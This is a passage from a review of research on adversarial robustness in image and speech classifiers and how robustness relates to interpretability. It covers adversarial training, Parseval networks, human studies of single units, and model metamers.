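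For a linear classifier, the inner search can be solved exactly. An attacker with an l-infinity limit of ε can lower the score for the right label by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the task with one strong and 10,000 weak features, with ε set to 0.06, a weak feature with weight w adds 0.03w on average to the score for the right label, but the attacker can subtract 0.06w. The strong feature with the same weight adds 0.90w on average, and the attacker can still subtract only 0.06w. Training on the worst case therefore favours dropping the weak features.

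Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, when the weak features average at least 0.04y. Ordinary training gave over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 95% for both. Adversarial training thus mainly reduces reliance on non-robust features. It also reduces amplification, but only of changes that raise the loss.

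### Keeping each layer from enlarging changes

Limiting every layer's Lipschitz constant addresses amplification directly. In an early example, *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) aimed to keep the constant of each hidden layer at or below 1, so that the product of these constants would also be at most 1. For AlexNet, by comparison, the product of the layers' bounds was about 790,000.

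If the rows of a weight matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, all its singular values are 1. Enforcing this exactly would be slow, so the researchers followed each ordinary training step with a small correction:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This correction changes a singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which lowers values above 1 and raises those below it. With β = 0.0003, their setting for CIFAR-10, one correction lowers a singular value of 2 only to 1.9982, but a full training run included about 78,000 corrections. They also replaced the sums in residual connections with weighted averages, because the sum of two functions with Lipschitz constant 1 can have a constant of 2.

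With this method, a network can still use non-robust features. If two classes differ by 0.1 along a faint pattern, the hidden layers can pass on the whole difference but can't enlarge it. The last layer would then need large weights to give a confident answer, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for residual networks. The perturbations come from FGSM, and their l2 size is a percentage of the picture's.

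| Training | Unaltered | 1% change | 2.2% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| Parseval | 96.28% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| Adversarial | 95.49% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| Parseval and adversarial | 96.08% | 86.89% | 84.53% |

Parseval training alone helped much less than adversarial training, but the comparison favours adversarial training, which used one-step examples like those in the test. All the accuracies under attack are probably too high, because the test used FGSM, and PGD usually finds more damaging perturbations.

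Luo reviews many later ways of limiting Lipschitz constants, including orthogonal convolutions and Lipschitz-continuous transformers. Such limits can also guarantee that a label stays the same under larger changes to the input, so researchers use them to certify decisions.

### What robustness costs

Adversarial training is slow because every update requires a new attack. With ten PGD steps, each batch takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. The Parseval correction adds very little time in convolutional networks.

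The effect of adversarial training on accuracy for unaltered pictures depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it could raise this accuracy when training pictures were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits. With the full training sets it lowered accuracy, and training against stronger attacks lowered it further. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training nearly doubled the error rate on unaltered pictures.

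Giving up useful but non-robust features would explain such a loss. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the loss that comes with robustness to changed conditions, which requires a network to give up patterns that predict the label only in the training data.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness across network designs. Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. On the paper's fitted curve, the perturbation that fools a classifier has an l-infinity size of about 0.046 at 60% accuracy and 0.016 at 80%. This may be because telling similar breeds of dog apart requires sensitivity to small differences.

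The best defended classifiers in the 2026 studies by Bunzel and by Reznik and colleagues still lose 17 or 18 percentage points of accuracy under attack. It is uncertain how much higher robust accuracy could go. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error rate, where p is how often the strong feature is right. If CIFAR-10 worked the same way, p would have to be at least 92% for the best model in Bunzel's survey to have its 6.4% error rate and 75.28% robust accuracy. A classifier using only the strong feature could then reach 92% robust accuracy. This estimate is very rough, because photographs don't divide into one strong feature and many weak ones.

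The robust accuracy that researchers can prove is lower still. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the best certified accuracy on handwritten digits was about 94% for an l-infinity limit of 0.3 and 73% for an l2 limit of 1.58. A network's true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy researchers can prove and the accuracy they measure under attack.

### Gradients that follow edges

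The first sign that robust networks might be easier to interpret came from their gradients. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as a picture, for networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the edges of the digits and objects for adversarially trained ones. The researchers did not process the gradients beyond scaling and clipping the values for display. They judged the pictures by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory".

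Part of this effect may follow directly from the training objective. For a small l-infinity limit, the inner search raises the loss by about

ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

so adversarial training pushes down the sum of the absolute gradients. The network still has to respond to something, and it can afford large gradients only where they help most, which may often be at edges. A clean map is therefore evidence that the network ignores most scattered pixels. It doesn't explain how the network uses the edges.

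The researchers also followed the gradients much further than in training, allowing changes of l2 size 40 rather than 1 on Restricted ImageNet. For robust networks, the altered pictures often looked like members of another class, while for ordinary networks they looked like noisy versions of the original.

*Secure Diagnostics* (2025) applied robust ImageNet classifiers to X-rays and reported that their maps highlight bones and fracture lines. This is encouraging, but a map may seem right because it highlights the places a person would look, without showing what determined the classifier's answer. All these results concern the decision as a whole, not the units inside the network.

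### Recovering a picture from its activations

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 networks. They started from one picture, x₁, and changed its pixels to make its activations in that layer match those of another picture, x₂. Ilyas and colleagues had used the same procedure to build their robust training set. In an ordinary network, the result still looked like x₁, although its activations nearly matched those of x₂. In a robust network, the result looked like x₂, even when the search started from noise or the pictures came from classes that the network had never seen.

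The evidence is mostly example pictures, but one measurement also supports the claim. The researchers limited how far the search could move from x₁ and recorded how closely the activations could match. A small change was enough for a close match in an ordinary network, but a robust network required a change far larger than any it had met in training. Its resistance therefore extended beyond the small region around each picture where training had enforced it.

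Engstrom and colleagues then applied feature visualisation to single units. In ordinary networks, the results were mostly meaningless to people. In robust networks, visualising a given unit from different starting pictures produced the same recognisable property, such as stripes or red limbs. That property also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. The method needed none of the usual precautions against noise.

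This suggests that both the whole layer and its single units became easier to interpret. But the researchers judged the units by eye and looked only at extreme responses.

### Asking people to predict single units

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people understand single units. They chose 84 units at random from each of nine networks, including an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Thirty people judged each unit.

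The explanatory pictures were either real photographs or synthetic pictures made to excite the unit. With synthetic pictures, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and better than on every other network except GoogLeNet. With real photographs, scores were around 80%, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Real photographs were far more helpful than synthetic ones, even for the robust network.

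Robust training more likely improved the synthetic pictures than gave the units simpler meanings, because simpler meanings should also have helped people with real photographs, and people did no better with those. A search has fewer directions in which it can raise an activation with meaningless noise in a robust network than in an ordinary one. This helps anyone who uses synthetic pictures, but it doesn't make the unit itself easier to understand.

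The test was also easy, because the two photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it with less extreme photographs on the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained on image captions. Moving only to the 99th percentile of activations reduced scores sharply with real photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. They didn't repeat this harder test on the robust network, so we don't know how well people can predict its ordinary responses. They also tested only one robust network, so the comparison may not hold for others.

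### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes that people ignore, but it doesn't directly teach the network to use the differences that people notice. For example, a network that answered "cat" to every picture would be perfectly robust without distinguishing between any of the pictures.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this second kind of mismatch in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are inputs that differ physically but that a system treats as the same. The researchers started from noise and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of the network as a photograph did. They kept only the images that the network also classified the same way as the photograph. People then sorted these images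 into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

People recognised metamers from the early layers of ordinary networks but did little better than chance on those from the last layers. Training without labels didn't solve this problem, nor did training on pictures altered to make texture less useful. Adversarial training made late-layer metamers clearly more recognisable in every visual network tested, whereas training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still found the metamers of adversarially trained networks harder to recognise than natural pictures.

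Inverting a robust network's activations does produce more recognisable pictures, as Engstrom and colleagues found, but people asked to name what they see often fail. This experiment matched whole layers, so it doesn't show which units are responsible. It does show that a robust network's activations can contain everything the network needs to answer "dog" but not what a person would need.

### One aim or two?

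Some researchers regard work on robustness and interpretability as parts of one project, because methods designed for one often help the other. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) compared networks that predict the emotion of a piece of music. A model designed to be interpretable withstood attacks about as well as adversarially trained models, although it had not been trained on any. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) used measurements of single units to design a defence. Successful attacks shifted activity from units important to the true class to units important to the wrong one, much as Bau and colleagues had found. Failed attacks lowered activations everywhere.

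Some of the reported links between robustness and interpretability are partly true by definition. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that more vulnerable models are less interpretable, but one of its measures of interpretability is how large a perturbation an attack needs to succeed. A robust model will score well on that measure whether or not anyone can understand it.

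A network can also be robust or interpretable without being both. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* describes a model that is interpretable by design but not robust. The classifier that sums 10,000 interchangeable weak features is also simple enough to describe in one sentence, yet a tiny perturbation reverses its decision. A classifier that adds up thousands of robust features with irregular weights could be robust, but nobody could follow its decisions. Robustness requires the label to stay the same under certain changes to the input, while interpretability requires that a person can predict what the network will do. Research on one helps with the other when the patterns people can't interpret are also the fragile ones.

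### Does robustness cause legibility?

Feather and colleagues found little support for the idea that robustness itself, however a network acquires it, makes the network easier to interpret. If it did, the more robust of two networks should usually be the easier one to interpret. Across 26 visual models, robustness correlated with the recognisability of metamers at 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

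They also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its activations. The other began with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often than the second's, mainly those from the middle layers.

Another possibility is that robustness and legibility both come from using fewer features. Tsipras and colleagues obtained a robust linear classifier by ordinary training on only the pixels that correlated well with the label, and in toy models adversarial training reduced superposition. But robustness doesn't always require activations to vary in fewer dimensions. Cisse and colleagues counted how many dimensions held 99% of the variation in activations in fully connected networks with 2,048 units per layer, trained on CIFAR-10. In the fourth hidden layer,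 it took 0.5% of the dimensions (about 10) after ordinary training, 0.4% (about 8) after adversarial training and 56% (about 1,150) after Parseval training. Yet the Parseval network withstood one-step attacks about as well as the adversarially trained one.

The number of dimensions is an imperfect count of features, because a faint but useful pattern could lie in the remaining 1% of the variation. Cisse and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that robustness requires a compact representation. It doesn't show whether interpretability requires one, because they didn't test whether people could interpret the Parseval network. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit is active and how well people understand it, so sparse activity alone doesn't seem to make a unit easy to understand.

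Which features a network uses probably matters more for interpretability than how many it uses. Tsipras et al. and Engstrom et al. both argue that the set of perturbations allowed in training carries information about human perception, because it consists of changes people ignore. If so, training with a set that matches perception better should make a network easier to interpret.

Feather and colleagues' speech recognition experiments offer some support. They trained some networks against perturbations of the sound wave and others against perturbations of a cochleagram, which separates sound into frequency bands roughly as the inner ear does. Both kinds of training made the networks more robust, but people recognised more words in the metamers of the networks trained on perturbed cochleagrams. The sizes of the two kinds of perturbation aren't directly comparable, so the cochleagram's similarity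 to human hearing may not be the only reason for the difference.

Adversarial training also made a network's metamers more recognisable to other networks. This suggests that the training removes quirks specific to that network, which would make it easier to interpret even if it used as many features as before.
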